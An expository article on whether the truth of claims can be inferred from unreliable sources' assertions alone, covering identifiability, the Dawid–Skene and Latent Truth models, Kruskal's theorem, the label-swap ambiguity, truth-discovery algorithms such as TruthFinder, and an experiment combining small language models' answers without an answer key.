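# Can truth be recovered from human assertions alone? Identifiability, shared error and anchoring evidence

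## What would it mean to identify truth from assertions alone?

Truth inference is the problem of working out which claims are true from a record of what people, documents, websites or machines have asserted. The record shows that A said X, but not whether X is true. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a web search for the height of Mount Everest, which returned pages with the figures 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. Anyone can check that the pages contain those figures, but at most one figure is correct. A reader could use the reliability of the pages to pick the right figure, or the right figure to judge the pages, but usually knows neither and has to infer both at once from how the pages agree and disagree.

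A program that learns only from text faces this difficulty throughout its training data, which consist of things people wrote, without labels showing which are true. A language model learns how likely one string of words is to follow another, which is different from the probability that the claim in the string is true. This distinction is central to *The Case for Scientist AI*, in which the AI research organisation LawZero proposes to record contested claims as facts about who said what.

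### Reports and the hidden truth

A source is anything that makes assertions. The report X_i is what source i asserts about a given claim, and T is the claim's truth value. T is a latent variable, meaning that it has a definite value and influences the data but does not appear in them.

To infer T from reports, statisticians write down a generative model, which *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes as a recipe for producing a data set at random from a set of parameters. For reports, the model draws a truth value for the claim, then draws a report for each source, with probabilities that depend on the truth value and the source's reliability. Nobody thinks assertions really arise this way, but the model is useful because an analyst can work backwards from the observed reports to find the truth values and reliabilities that would have made them likely.

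### Identifiability

The backward step may have more than one answer. Let θ stand for all the unknown parameters (here, the sources' error rates and the proportion of claims that are true) and let P_θ be the distribution of reports that those parameters produce. The parameters are identifiable if

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′,

so that no two different settings give the same distribution. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, point out that the question starts from hypothetical exact knowledge of that distribution, as if the reports had never stopped coming in. It is therefore not a question about sample size. It is a precondition for estimation all the same, since no estimator can reliably converge on a parameter that the distribution leaves open.

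In the simplest failure of identification, we know only the product of two numbers. If ab = 12, the pair could be 3 and 4, or 2 and 6, and measuring the product more precisely does not help. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a function of the parameters as identifiable when it has the same value for every parameter setting that fits the observed distribution. The product is identifiable in this sense even though a and b are not, so an analyst can sometimes recover part of what she wants when she cannot recover all of it.

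A parameter is partially identified when the distribution confines it to a range but not to a single value. (Econometricians also call this "set identification", one of more than two dozen terms for identification that Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts in their literature.) Suppose we know that a source affirms 30 percent of all claims, wrongly affirms at most 10 percent of the false ones, and wrongly denies at most 10 percent of the true ones. The proportion of true claims must then be between about 22 and 33 percent. More reports from the same source would not narrow that range.

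### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model of unreliable reports comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) noted that many entries in a patient's record are subject to error, and sought to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patient's true state. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, report that five anaesthetists in that study rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. They warn that treating the most senior clinician as infallible and judging the others against her would bias the others' estimated error rates.

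In the model, each claim has one of K possible answers, and the true answer is k with probability d(k). Each source has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that it gives each answer for each possible true answer:

A_i(k′, k) = Pr(X_i = k′ | T = k).

A perfect source has ones on the diagonal of this table and zeros elsewhere. A source's table is the same for every claim, so the basic model cannot represent some claims being harder than others.

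The remaining assumption is conditional independence: once the truth value is given, one source's report carries no further information about another's. The reports themselves are far from independent. Two competent anaesthetists will agree about most patients, because both are responding to the patient's condition. Conditional independence means that the patient's condition is the only reason they agree. Under it, the probability of any pattern of reports from M sources is

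Pr(X_1 = k_1, …, X_M = k_M) = Σ_k d(k) · A_1(k_1, k) · … · A_M(k_M, k),

which is an average over the possible truths, weighted by how common each one is. The assumption is a strong one. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, note that people who have had similar training may respond alike to the same items, and then it fails.

If an analyst knows the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two categories, the second four times as common as the first. Two annotators choose the first category and one chooses the second. A majority vote would pick the first, but Bayes' rule gives the second a probability of 0.89, because it is more common and the annotator who chose it is the most accurate of the three.

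When nobody knows the matrices, Dawid and Skene's method starts from a provisional guess about the true answers, such as the majority opinion. It works out the error rates that the guess implies, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until nothing changes. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which they called "slow but sure". Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, used a version to combine nine small language models' answers to 1,560 test questions, with no answer key. The combined answers were right 76.9 percent of the time, 2.0 points better than the best single model.

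The most convenient special case has yes/no claims, half of them true, and sources that are equally accurate on true and false ones. One number then describes each source: its accuracy p_i, the probability that it reports correctly. Code "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, for reports and truth values alike. On claims with truth value T, source i reports T with probability p_i and −T otherwise, so its average report is

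p_i · T + (1 − p_i) · (−T) = (2p_i − 1) · T.

The factor a_i = 2p_i − 1 is the source's signal strength. It is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses, and −1 for one that is always wrong, which is as informative as a perfect source to anyone who knows to reverse it. A single source's accuracy is not identifiable in this model, because the source affirms a share ½p_i + ½(1 − p_i) = ½ of the claims whatever its accuracy. Observed alone, a source that is always right and one that guesses therefore leave statistically identical records.

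### Four questions that are easy to run together

Walter and Irwig also analyse a good test case, a set of chest X-rays for which no error-free diagnosis was available. Three experienced readers examined films of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and recorded whether each man had pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining of the lung. All three saw it in 34 men, none saw it in 1,513, and they disagreed on the other 145.

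The pattern of reports may not determine the readers' error rates. Each reader has an unknown false-positive rate and false-negative rate, and the prevalence of the condition is also unknown, so three readers give seven unknowns. Their yes/no reports can combine in eight ways, which gives seven free proportions. Two readers give five unknowns and three free proportions, and one reader gives three unknowns and one free proportion. Accordingly, Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, find that one annotator is generally insufficient, and so are two without further information.

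Having enough proportions is necessary for a unique answer but does not guarantee one. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes/no reports that has 14 parameters and 15 free proportions. The distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings produce each one. The count also assumes conditional independence. Walter and Irwig estimate that the second reader is the least accurate of the three, but add that the same data are consistent with correlated errors between the first and third readers. If those two tended to make the same mistakes, the second reader's low estimated accuracy could be partly an artefact of the model.

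Even if the rates are identifiable, we still have to decide which of the two hidden classes contains the men with thickening. Walter and Irwig estimate that 5.4 percent of the men have thickening, and that the first reader misses 23.5 percent of those cases and raises a false alarm on 1.1 percent of healthy men. If we exchange the two classes, which statisticians call a label swap, then 94.6 percent of the men have thickening, and the first reader misses 98.9 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 76.5 percent of healthy men. The swapped version fits the table of reports equally well. We reject it because we believe that radiologists do better than chance, a belief that comes from outside the table.

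When true and false claims are equally common, the base rate cannot help distinguish accurate sources from inverted ones. Sources with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 unanimously affirm 18 percent of claims, and so do sources with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every other pattern of reports is also equally frequent in the two cases. Hanada and Futami resolve the ambiguity by assuming that one designated annotator says "yes" more often when the truth is yes than when it is no. That assumption is safe in many settings but less safe where deception is common, since, as Passonneau and Carpenter observe, the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many of the annotators are adversarial.

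Choosing an orientation also does not show that either hidden class is the truth, because the classes are whatever best accounts for the agreement among the reports. Rozza and colleagues point out that the reliabilities they estimate are relative to their model and need not equal the experts' real chances of being correct. If the sources share a belief, Z, that is wrong about some fraction ε of claims (the shared error rate), their agreement will point to Z and not to T. Distinguishing Z from T requires an anchor, meaning evidence about T that does not depend on the shared belief, such as a checked claim or an independent measurement.

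Whether there are enough data is a separate question. In the X-ray study, the first reader's false-positive rate of 1.1 percent has a standard error of only 0.4 points, because nearly all the men were healthy and so provided evidence about it. His false-negative rate rests on the roughly 90 men the model estimates were ill. Its standard error is 11.2 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 45 percent. More films would narrow this range. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that the number of jointly judged items needed to estimate how often two sources give a particular pair of answers grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the margin takes about four times as many items. Estimating the frequency of every possible pattern of answers takes far more, because twenty sources answering yes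 or no can produce over a million patterns.

Of all these difficulties, scarcity of data is the only one that unlimited data cure. More films from the same three readers would not supply a missing equation, and they would fit the swapped version just as well as the original. Nor would they turn a shared belief into the truth. Hanada and Futami make a similar observation about scoring a predictive model against fallible labels: with a fixed number of annotators, more examples generally leave the bias where it was. (The EM algorithm can also settle on a solution that is only locally the best, even when the data determine a better one, but that is a fault in the computation and not in the evidence.)

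Finally, a physician will want to know whether a particular patient has the condition. For 23 men, the first reader reported thickening and the other two did not. Applying Bayes' rule to Walter and Irwig's estimates gives each of these men about a 27 percent probability of having the condition. Even if ten million more films confirmed the estimated error rates exactly, that probability would stay the same, because the uncertainty comes from having only three fallible opinions about each man. More readers for the same man's film would help. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues reports that, with known error rates and conditional independence, the probability of settling on the wrong answer falls exponentially as the number of sources grows.

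## When does agreement among sources reveal how reliable each one is?

For yes/no claims, M sources bring 2M + 1 unknowns and 2^M − 1 free proportions. Two sources therefore give fewer proportions than unknowns (three for five), three sources, as in the X-ray study, give equal numbers (seven of each), and four give more than enough proportions (fifteen for nine unknowns).

Allowing more possible answers does not make two sources sufficient. With K answers, two sources give (K − 1)(2K + 1) unknowns but only (K − 1)(K + 1) free proportions. The shortfall is K(K − 1), which is 2 for yes/no claims and 12 for four-option questions. With three sources, the free proportions outnumber the unknowns once there are at least three possible answers (26 to 20 when there are three). But having at least as many proportions as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, so we still have to solve the equations.

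### Three sources and a yes/no claim

The algebra is shortest in the special case where one number, the signal strength a_i, describes each source, and its average report (coded +1 or −1) is a_i · T. Multiply the reports of two sources on the same claim. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Conditional independence means that, for a given truth value, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

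E[X_i X_j | T] = (a_i T)(a_j T) = a_i a_j T² = a_i a_j.

T² is 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the truth value has dropped out. Write c_ij for the average product over all claims. It equals the rate at which the two sources agree minus the rate at which they disagree, and when half the claims are true it is the ordinary correlation between their reports. Anyone holding the reports can compute it without knowing a single truth value, and it satisfies

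c_ij = a_i a_j.

One pair of sources gives one such product. If c_12 is 0.48 and half the claims are true, the accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.98 and 0.75, or 1 and 0.74. Assuming that both sources beat chance, source 1's accuracy is partially identified, somewhere between 0.74 and 1. A third source supplies two more products, and the strengths of sources 2 and 3 then cancel:

c_12 · c_13 / c_23 = (a_1 a_2)(a_1 a_3) / (a_2 a_3) = a_1².

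Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that the signal strengths are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The analyst does not see these numbers. She sees that sources 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of claims, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent, which gives correlations of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. From these she computes

a_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so a_1 is 0.8 and source 1's accuracy is 0.9. (The root −0.8 is also a solution, and the label swap accounts for it.) Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the other two strengths, 0.6 and 0.4.

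*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to produce training labels for machine learning when nobody has labelled the data by hand. The sources are rough rules. To find television interviews with Bernie Sanders, for instance, an analyst might combine a face-recognition program with a search of the captions for his name. With more than three sources, there are multiple triples, which give somewhat different answers on finite data, so the method takes their mean or median.

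The formula fails when a source guesses. If source 3 is right half the time, a_3, c_13 and c_23 are all zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. The analyst can tell from the zeros that source 3 is useless, but she is left with c_12 and the original two-source problem.

A source only slightly better than a guesser does nearly as much damage as a guesser. Suppose source 3's accuracy is 0.52, which makes c_23 equal to 0.024. With ten thousand claims, each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.01. If the measured c_23 is 0.034, the formula gives source 1 an accuracy of 0.84. If it is 0.014, a_1² comes out above 1, which is impossible. With the original third source, errors of the same size in c_23 would keep the estimate between 0.89 and 0.91.

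Many sources, like the first X-ray reader, judge true claims more accurately than false ones, or the reverse. To allow for this, let d be the proportion of claims that are true, and let δ_i be the probability that source i affirms a true claim minus the probability that it affirms a false one. With reports coded 1 and 0, the covariance of two sources' reports is d(1 − d)δ_iδ_j, so the same cancellation gives δ_i√(d(1 − d)) for each source.

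Separating δ_i from d requires all three sources together. For each claim, we multiply the three reports' deviations from their sources' averages. The mean of this product over claims is d(1 − d)(1 − 2d)δ_1δ_2δ_3. Dividing it by the quantities already found leaves (1 − 2d)/√(d(1 − d)), which has a different value for every d. The three averages, three covariances and one three-way term therefore determine all seven unknowns, except that the two classes can be exchanged.

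### From reliabilities to single claims

Once the accuracies are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each claim is true. If half the claims are true, the odds for any claim start at 1 to 1. Source i multiplies those odds by p_i/(1 − p_i) if it affirms the claim and divides them by that factor if it denies the claim. For the three sources in the example, the factors are 9, 4 and 7/3. When all three affirm a claim, the odds are 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1, so the claim is true with probability 84/85, or about 0.99. When source 1 affirms it and the others deny it, the odds are 9 ÷ (4 × 7/3) = 27 to 28, a probability of about 0.49.

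| Reports | Share of all claims | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 0.99 |
| Source 3 dissents | 23% | 0.94 |
| Source 2 dissents | 15% | 0.84 |
| Source 1 dissents | 11% | 0.51 |

Choosing the more probable answer every time is right on 90.2 percent of claims, hardly better than the 90 percent that source 1 achieves alone. The two weaker sources mainly add information about which answers to trust. The answer is nearly certain on half the claims, while on a ninth of all claims the two possible answers are almost equally likely.

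The rule is a weighted vote in which each source's weight is the logarithm of p_i/(1 − p_i). According to results reviewed in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019), this is the best possible rule for independent sources. A source that guesses has zero weight, and one that is usually wrong has negative weight. In the example, the weighted vote always agrees with the majority, but source 1 would outvote the other two if its accuracy were slightly higher, above 28/31 (about 0.903). A small error in the estimated accuracies can therefore reverse the verdict on the 11 percent of claims where source 1 disagrees with both other sources. This barely affects overall accuracy, because the two answers are almost equally probable on those claims.

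### Kruskal's theorem

For claims with more than two possible answers, the standard result is a theorem about three-way tables that the mathematician J. Kruskal proved in the 1970s. Turn each source's confusion matrix on its side, so that the table has one row for each possible truth. The Kruskal rank of the table is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted combination of the others. If there are r possible truths, each of which sometimes occurs, and the three sources' Kruskal ranks satisfy

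I_1 + I_2 + I_3 ≥ 2r + 2,

then the distribution of their reports determines all three tables and the proportion of each truth, up to a relabelling of the truths.

For yes/no claims r is 2, so the ranks must add up to 6. A table with two rows has a rank of at most 2, so all three sources must reach it. Two rows of probabilities are linearly dependent only when they are identical, which means the source reports the same way whether the claim is true or false. Kruskal's condition for yes/no claims is therefore that none of the three sources guesses, which matches the division by zero above.

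With three possible answers, the ranks must add up to at least 8 out of a maximum of 9, so one source can fall short by one. Suppose a doctor always recognises diseases A and B but has never heard of C, and tosses a coin between A and B for patients who have C. Her row for C is the average of the other two, so the three rows are dependent, but any two of them are independent. Her rank is therefore 2, and the theorem still applies if the other two sources have rank 3. A doctor who cannot tell B from C has two identical rows and a rank of 1. The sum is then at most 7, so the theorem no longer applies.

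Kruskal's condition fails only for exceptional parameter values, such as those for sources that guess. Because the parameter space includes these values, yes/no models are not strictly identifiable, as *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (Ouyang and Xu, 2021) recounts. Allman and colleagues show that the exceptional values satisfy certain polynomial equations and so occupy no volume in the parameter space, much as a line occupies no area in a plane. They call such models generically identifiable and argue that this explains why statisticians have used them successfully for decades.

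Generic identifiability is less reassuring when something pushes sources towards the exceptional values, as sometimes happens. A paid worker who clicks at random to collect the fee has an accuracy of exactly one half on two-option questions, and a program may do no better than chance on questions beyond its ability. EuroLLM-1.7B, one of the nine language models that Rozza and colleagues tested, scored 22.9, 25.7 and 26.5 percent on three sets of four-option questions, where guessing would score 25 percent.

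Allman and colleagues also extend the theorem to larger numbers of sources by sorting them into three groups and treating each group as a single source. Two yes/no sources together can produce four patterns of reports, three can produce eight, and so on. Two groups with at least r possible patterns each, plus one leftover source, are enough to distinguish r hidden classes, because the three groups' ranks then add up to r + r + 2. This takes 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 sources (the brackets mean rounding up), which is three sources for two classes, five for three or four classes, and 21 for a thousand.

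The extension lets an analyst relax the assumption that all claims are equally hard. She could assume four hidden classes (true and easy, true and hard, false and easy, false and hard), and five yes/no sources would generically identify the error rates in each. She would have to specify the number of classes in advance, because the theorem assumes it is known. There would also be 24 ways to assign the four names to the classes.

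### Specialists

Data on pairs of sources are not enough in general to reveal how reliable each source is because, as Kruskal pointed out, a two-way table with two or more hidden classes never has a unique decomposition. Pairs do need less data than triples, however, and in their 2019 paper on pairwise co-occurrences, Ibrahim and colleagues make up for the missing information with an assumption about the sources. In its ideal form, the assumption is that every possible answer has a specialist, a source that always gives that answer when it is correct and never when it is not.

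Suppose one doctor diagnoses measles in every patient who has it and in nobody else. A second doctor's diagnoses of the patients she identifies then show how he diagnoses measles cases, and the frequencies of those diagnoses form the measles column of his confusion matrix.

The analyst does not need to know who the specialist is. Some of the patients whom a less reliable doctor diagnoses with measles have other diseases, so the second doctor's diagnoses of the whole group are a weighted average of his columns. The columns are the corners of the region that all such averages fill, and a fast algorithm can find them.

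The result still holds when specialists are only nearly perfect, with an error that grows as they become less reliable. A second theorem in the same paper doesn't need near-perfect specialists, but it requires two separate groups of sources whose error patterns are sufficiently varied. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe this as requiring specialists for every answer in both groups, and call the assumptions "restrictive and somewhat unnatural". They show that one set of specialists is enough if the analyst can fill in the tables for pairs of sources that never judged the same items. Like Kruskal's theorem, these results don't determine which label belongs to which class.

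For yes/no claims, an ideal specialist in truth would be an infallible source, one that affirms every true claim and no false one. Few bodies of testimony contain such a source, and the pairwise tables are not enough to confirm that one exists. The method can still work tolerably when the assumption is only roughly right. On labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the more accurate version of Ibrahim and colleagues' method mislabelled 14.6 percent of the items in one data set, while a majority vote mislabelled 26.9 percent. In another data set, the figures were 15.5 and 17.9 percent.

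### Two tests in two populations

In medicine, a third test is often unavailable, but investigators can use a second group of patients instead. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests are enough if both are applied to the same people in two populations with different rates of disease. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, count six unknowns (two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each population) and six free proportions in the data, three from each population.

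The method works because the population takes the place of a third source. Where a patient lives is weak evidence about whether he is ill, and if the tests behave identically in both places, it gives no further information about his results once we know whether he is ill. The share of people who test positive on test i differs between the populations by δ_i(d_1 − d_2), where d_1 and d_2 are the prevalences and δ_i is, as before, the test's power to separate the sick from the healthy. The ratio of the two tests' differences therefore gives their relative power. If the prevalences are equal, both differences are zero, because where a patient lives is then no evidence about whether he is ill.

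*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions behind the method: the prevalences differ, each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the tests' errors are conditionally independent. Each assumption can fail in practice. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar. They also stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population, which casts doubt on the second assumption, and that two tests based on the same biology may err together.

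A comparable case for assertions would be two newspapers that both cover two subjects, one in which most rumours are true and one in which most are false. Constant error rates would mean that each paper is as likely to print a false rumour about a film star as one about a central bank. That seems doubtful, since papers check some subjects more carefully than others. Ouyang and Xu study models in which the response probabilities themselves vary with observed characteristics, but these models have more parameters and need further conditions to be identifiable.

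### The label swap

For yes/no claims, every result so far leaves the label swap open. Reversing every truth value and every signal strength changes no observable frequency, since

(−a_i)(−T) = a_i T.

On the reversed reading of the three-source example, the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a claim that all three affirm has a 1/85 probability of being true.

A single liar among honest sources stands out because his reports correlate negatively with theirs. More generally, the correlations sort the sources into two opposed camps (one of which may be empty). The only remaining ambiguity is which camp tends to tell the truth.

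Assuming that every source beats chance would settle which reading is right. Ma and colleagues note that a weaker assumption is enough: the signal strengths add up to more than zero, so the sources are on balance more often right than wrong. The alternative is to find out independently whether some of the claims are true. In the example, checking one claim on which all three sources agree would favour one reading over the other by 84 to 1.

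A single assumption or a single checked claim resolves the ambiguity only if the sources are connected. Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers*, study the common case in which each source judges only a few of the claims. They draw a graph with a point for each source and a line between any two that have judged many claims in common. If the graph is in one piece, the reports determine the strengths, up to the swap, exactly when the graph contains a loop with an odd number of sources. A triangle is the shortest such loop and gives the three-source formula. A loop of five works in the same way, since

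c_12 · c_34 · c_51 / (c_23 · c_45) = a_1².

Agreement among four sources linked in a loop does not reveal how reliable each one is. Suppose that sources 1 and 3 never judge the same claim, nor do 2 and 4, and that the correlation is 0.48 for each of the four remaining pairs. Sources 1 and 3 could each have an accuracy of 0.9 and the others 0.8, or the reverse, and we could not tell which from more reports with the same pattern of assignments.

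If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece can be swapped independently. If one set of sources discusses medicine and another discusses local history, with nobody in common, we could reverse all the medical claims but not the historical ones, or vice versa, and the reports would fit equally well. With S unconnected topics there are 2^S labellings, so ten topics allow 1,024. Shared sources connect two topics only if reliability carries over from one to the other. If a physician's accuracy on medicine implies nothing about his accuracy on local history, his reports on the two topics are equivalent to reports from two different people.

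The assumption that sources are right on balance must then hold within each topic. Suppose the signal strengths add up to 1.8 in medicine and 1.4 in local history. Swapping true and false for the history claims changes the total from 3.2 to 0.4. Both totals are positive, so assuming only that the overall total is positive would not rule out either reading.

### Sources that do worse than chance

The swap is possible only when there is a single wrong answer. With two possible answers, sources that are always wrong agree with one another as perfectly as sources that are always right. With three or more, sources that are wrong may give different wrong answers. Rozza and colleagues prove a theorem for K ≥ 3 possible answers, assuming that errors are conditionally independent and that a source which errs is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. If at least three sources have reliabilities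 different from 1/K, the reliability of random guessing, then the unlabelled answers determine every source's reliability, even if no source beats chance.

Suppose each question has three possible answers, and three sources each pick one of the two wrong answers at random. Any two of them agree half the time. If the three sources were instead right two-thirds of the time and picked a wrong answer at random otherwise, any two would still agree half the time, so pairwise agreement cannot separate the two cases. The rate at which all three agree can, because it is 25 percent for the sources that are always wrong and 30.6 percent for the better ones.

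In the proof, Rozza and colleagues rescale each reliability π_i to

s_i = (Kπ_i − 1)/(K − 1),

which is zero for a guesser and 1 for a perfect source. For each possible answer they take the frequency with which a source gives it, subtract 1/K, multiply the results across sources, and add up over the answers. The average of this quantity for a pair of sources is

A_ij = ((K − 1)/K) · s_i s_j,

which stays the same if every s changes sign. For a triple it is

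A_ijk = ((K − 1)(K − 2)/K²) · s_i s_j s_k,

which does not. Dividing the triple quantity by the pair quantity isolates s_k, and hence

π_k = 1/K + ((K − 1)/(K − 2)) · A_ijk / A_ij.

For yes/no claims, K = 2, so the factor K − 2 makes the triple quantity zero whatever the reliabilities are, and we can't use it to determine their sign.

The assumption that errors spread evenly is essential. If most people who miss a question choose the same tempting wrong answer, the assumption that this answer is true and the sources are reliable may fit their reports well. When two of the language models in the study were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 to 44 percent of the time, 10 to 12 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent.

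Rozza and colleagues combined nine models with up to 3 billion parameters each, whose individual scores ranged from 24.4 to 75.0 percent. The 1,560 questions came from four standard benchmarks, and all but 120 arithmetic problems were multiple-choice. Each model answered each question eight times so that the method could use the spread of its answers. In each of ten random splits, the researchers estimated reliabilities from the models' answers to half of the questions and scored the combined answers on the other half. For comparison, they applied the same voting rule with reliabilities measured against an answer key.

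| Method | Uses an answer key? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, eight answers per model | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | – | 75.0% |
| Weights fitted to labels | Yes | 76.2% |
| Weights inferred from agreement | No | 76.9% |

Weights estimated from agreement alone did about as well as weights estimated from the answer key. The difference was 0.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of −0.6 to +2.0 after accounting for refitting on different questions, so neither is clearly better. Weighting by agreement helped most when the correct answer was available but not the most popular. It recovered 55.5 percent of those answers, compared with 6.2 percent for a majority vote.

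Combining the models did not always beat the best single model. With only one answer from each model, inferred weights reached 72.3 percent and fitted weights 73.0, both below the best model's score. When combining did help, most of the gain came from the arithmetic problems, where the best model was weak and others were strong. Combining gained almost nothing on the two largest benchmarks, which supplied 1,200 of the questions.

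The theorem does not assume that sources beat chance, but the computation partly relied on that assumption. When each model gave one answer, every split had a second solution that fitted the reports better than the one Rozza and colleagues used. This second solution assigned very low reliabilities to the strongest models, so their answers were counted as evidence against themselves, and it was right about 9 percent of the time. The algorithm avoided this solution because it started with each model's reliability set at 60 percent. When it started from 30 percent, it reached the bad solution on every split. With eight answers per model, the problem nearly disappeared. Of 250 runs from many starting points, 247 reached the same good solution, and the other three reached one that fitted far worse.

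The probabilities attached to individual answers were much less trustworthy than the ranking of the models. The combined answers had an average confidence of 99.1 percent but were right only 76.9 percent of the time. Part of this overconfidence arises because the calculation treats each model's eight answers as eight separate pieces of evidence. Counting them as one piece lowered the average confidence only to 91.7 percent.

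## Do truth-discovery systems recover the truth from conflicting websites?

The nine language models in that experiment all answered the same questions, but websites seldom cover the same items. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses listings of 1,263 computer-science books and their authors from 877 bookshops on the online marketplace AbeBooks.com. On average, a shop lists only 28 of the books, and a book has four different author lists. *SmartMTD* (Fang, Sheng and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar version of the data, in which one book has 55 sources and others have only one.

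Database researchers call the task of resolving such conflicts truth discovery. Most methods, much like Dawid and Skene's, alternate between two steps. They use the current estimate of each source's reliability to choose among the conflicting values, then use the chosen values to revise that estimate. The survey by Li and colleagues gives an example in which three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two sources list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and one lists Hawaii, but truth discovery chooses Hawaii because the source that lists it is more reliable.

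The example is weaker than it looks. The Hawaii source agrees with the majority on four of the five politicians for whom a majority exists, but so does one of the two Kenya sources; the other agrees on two. An algorithm that starts from the majority's answers and gives every source a positive weight will therefore choose Kenya at first. To switch to Hawaii, it must break a tie over Mahatma Gandhi's birthplace in favour of the Hawaii source, and then give the resulting difference in reliability enough weight for that source to outvote the two Kenya sources.

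### TruthFinder

Yin and colleagues proposed TruthFinder, one of the best-known iterative methods, in 2008. As Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) set it out in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, it starts by giving every source the same trust w, for example 0.8. Each value v then receives the score

σ(v) = −Σ ln(1 − w_i),

where the sum runs over the sources that assert v. If those sources err independently, the product of the terms (1 − w_i) is the probability that all of them are wrong, so a high score means that a joint error is unlikely. TruthFinder next adds a fraction of the scores of similar values, so that a list with two of a book's three authors lends some support to the full list. It converts the total into a confidence,

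C(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−γσ(v))),

where γ is a damping factor meant to compensate for sources that are not really independent. A source's new trust is the average confidence of everything it asserts. The loop repeats until the trust scores barely change, and the value with the highest confidence wins.

If two shops give one author list for a book and a third gives another, and each shop has a trust of 0.8, the confidences are 0.72 and 0.62 with a damping factor of 0.3 and no similarity between the lists. They add up to more than 1, although at most one list is correct, because the formula ignores sources that give a different value, as Dong and colleagues point out. Since σ is positive for any value with a provider, a value that one site asserts and a hundred contradict still scores above one half. The confidences can be useful for ranking values, but they are not probabilities of truth.

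### The Latent Truth Model

A book can have several authors and a film several actors, so more than one asserted value may be true. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) handles this by treating each possible author or actor as a separate yes/no claim. If a site lists any of a film's cast, it counts as denying every actor it leaves out, but a site that does not cover the film counts as making no report.

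In their example, one site lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint for a Harry Potter film, a second lists only Radcliffe, and a third lists Radcliffe, Watson and, wrongly, Johnny Depp. Grint and Depp have one vote each, so no voting threshold separates them. Weighting sites by accuracy does not help much either, because the second and third sites are each right about two of the four names. These two sites differ in the kind of error they make, since the second only omits true names while the third also adds a false one.

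The Latent Truth Model therefore gives each source two rates: its sensitivity (the probability that it affirms a true claim) and its false-positive rate. This is a Dawid–Skene model for yes/no claims, with the addition of prior distributions over the unknown rates. To fit it, Zhao and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each claim to assign it a provisional truth value.
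2. Take one claim and tally how often each source affirmed the other claims currently marked true, and how often it affirmed those marked false.
3. Use these tallies to compute the probability that the claim is true, and redraw its truth value with that probability.
4. Do the same for every claim, many times over, and average the draws after discarding the early rounds.

A single accuracy figure for each website cannot show whether its errors are mostly omissions or false claims. In the film data, Zhao and colleagues estimate that Fandango, a ticket seller, lists only 50 percent of true directors but almost never lists a false one. A listing on Fandango therefore multiplies the odds that a person directed the film by about 49, while an omission only halves them. The film database IMDb is more complete but lists false directors more often, so a listing there multiplies the odds by 9 and an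 omission divides them by 10.

The label swap is a problem here too. Zhao and colleagues warn that without a strong prior the model "could flip every truth" and still fit the data well. For the film data, their prior is equivalent to having already seen each source deny 10,000 false claims and affirm only 100. They note that these prior counts must be on the same scale as the number of facts to be effective. The model thus learns from the reports which sites are better than others, but its designers supply the assumption that sites rarely assert falsehoods.

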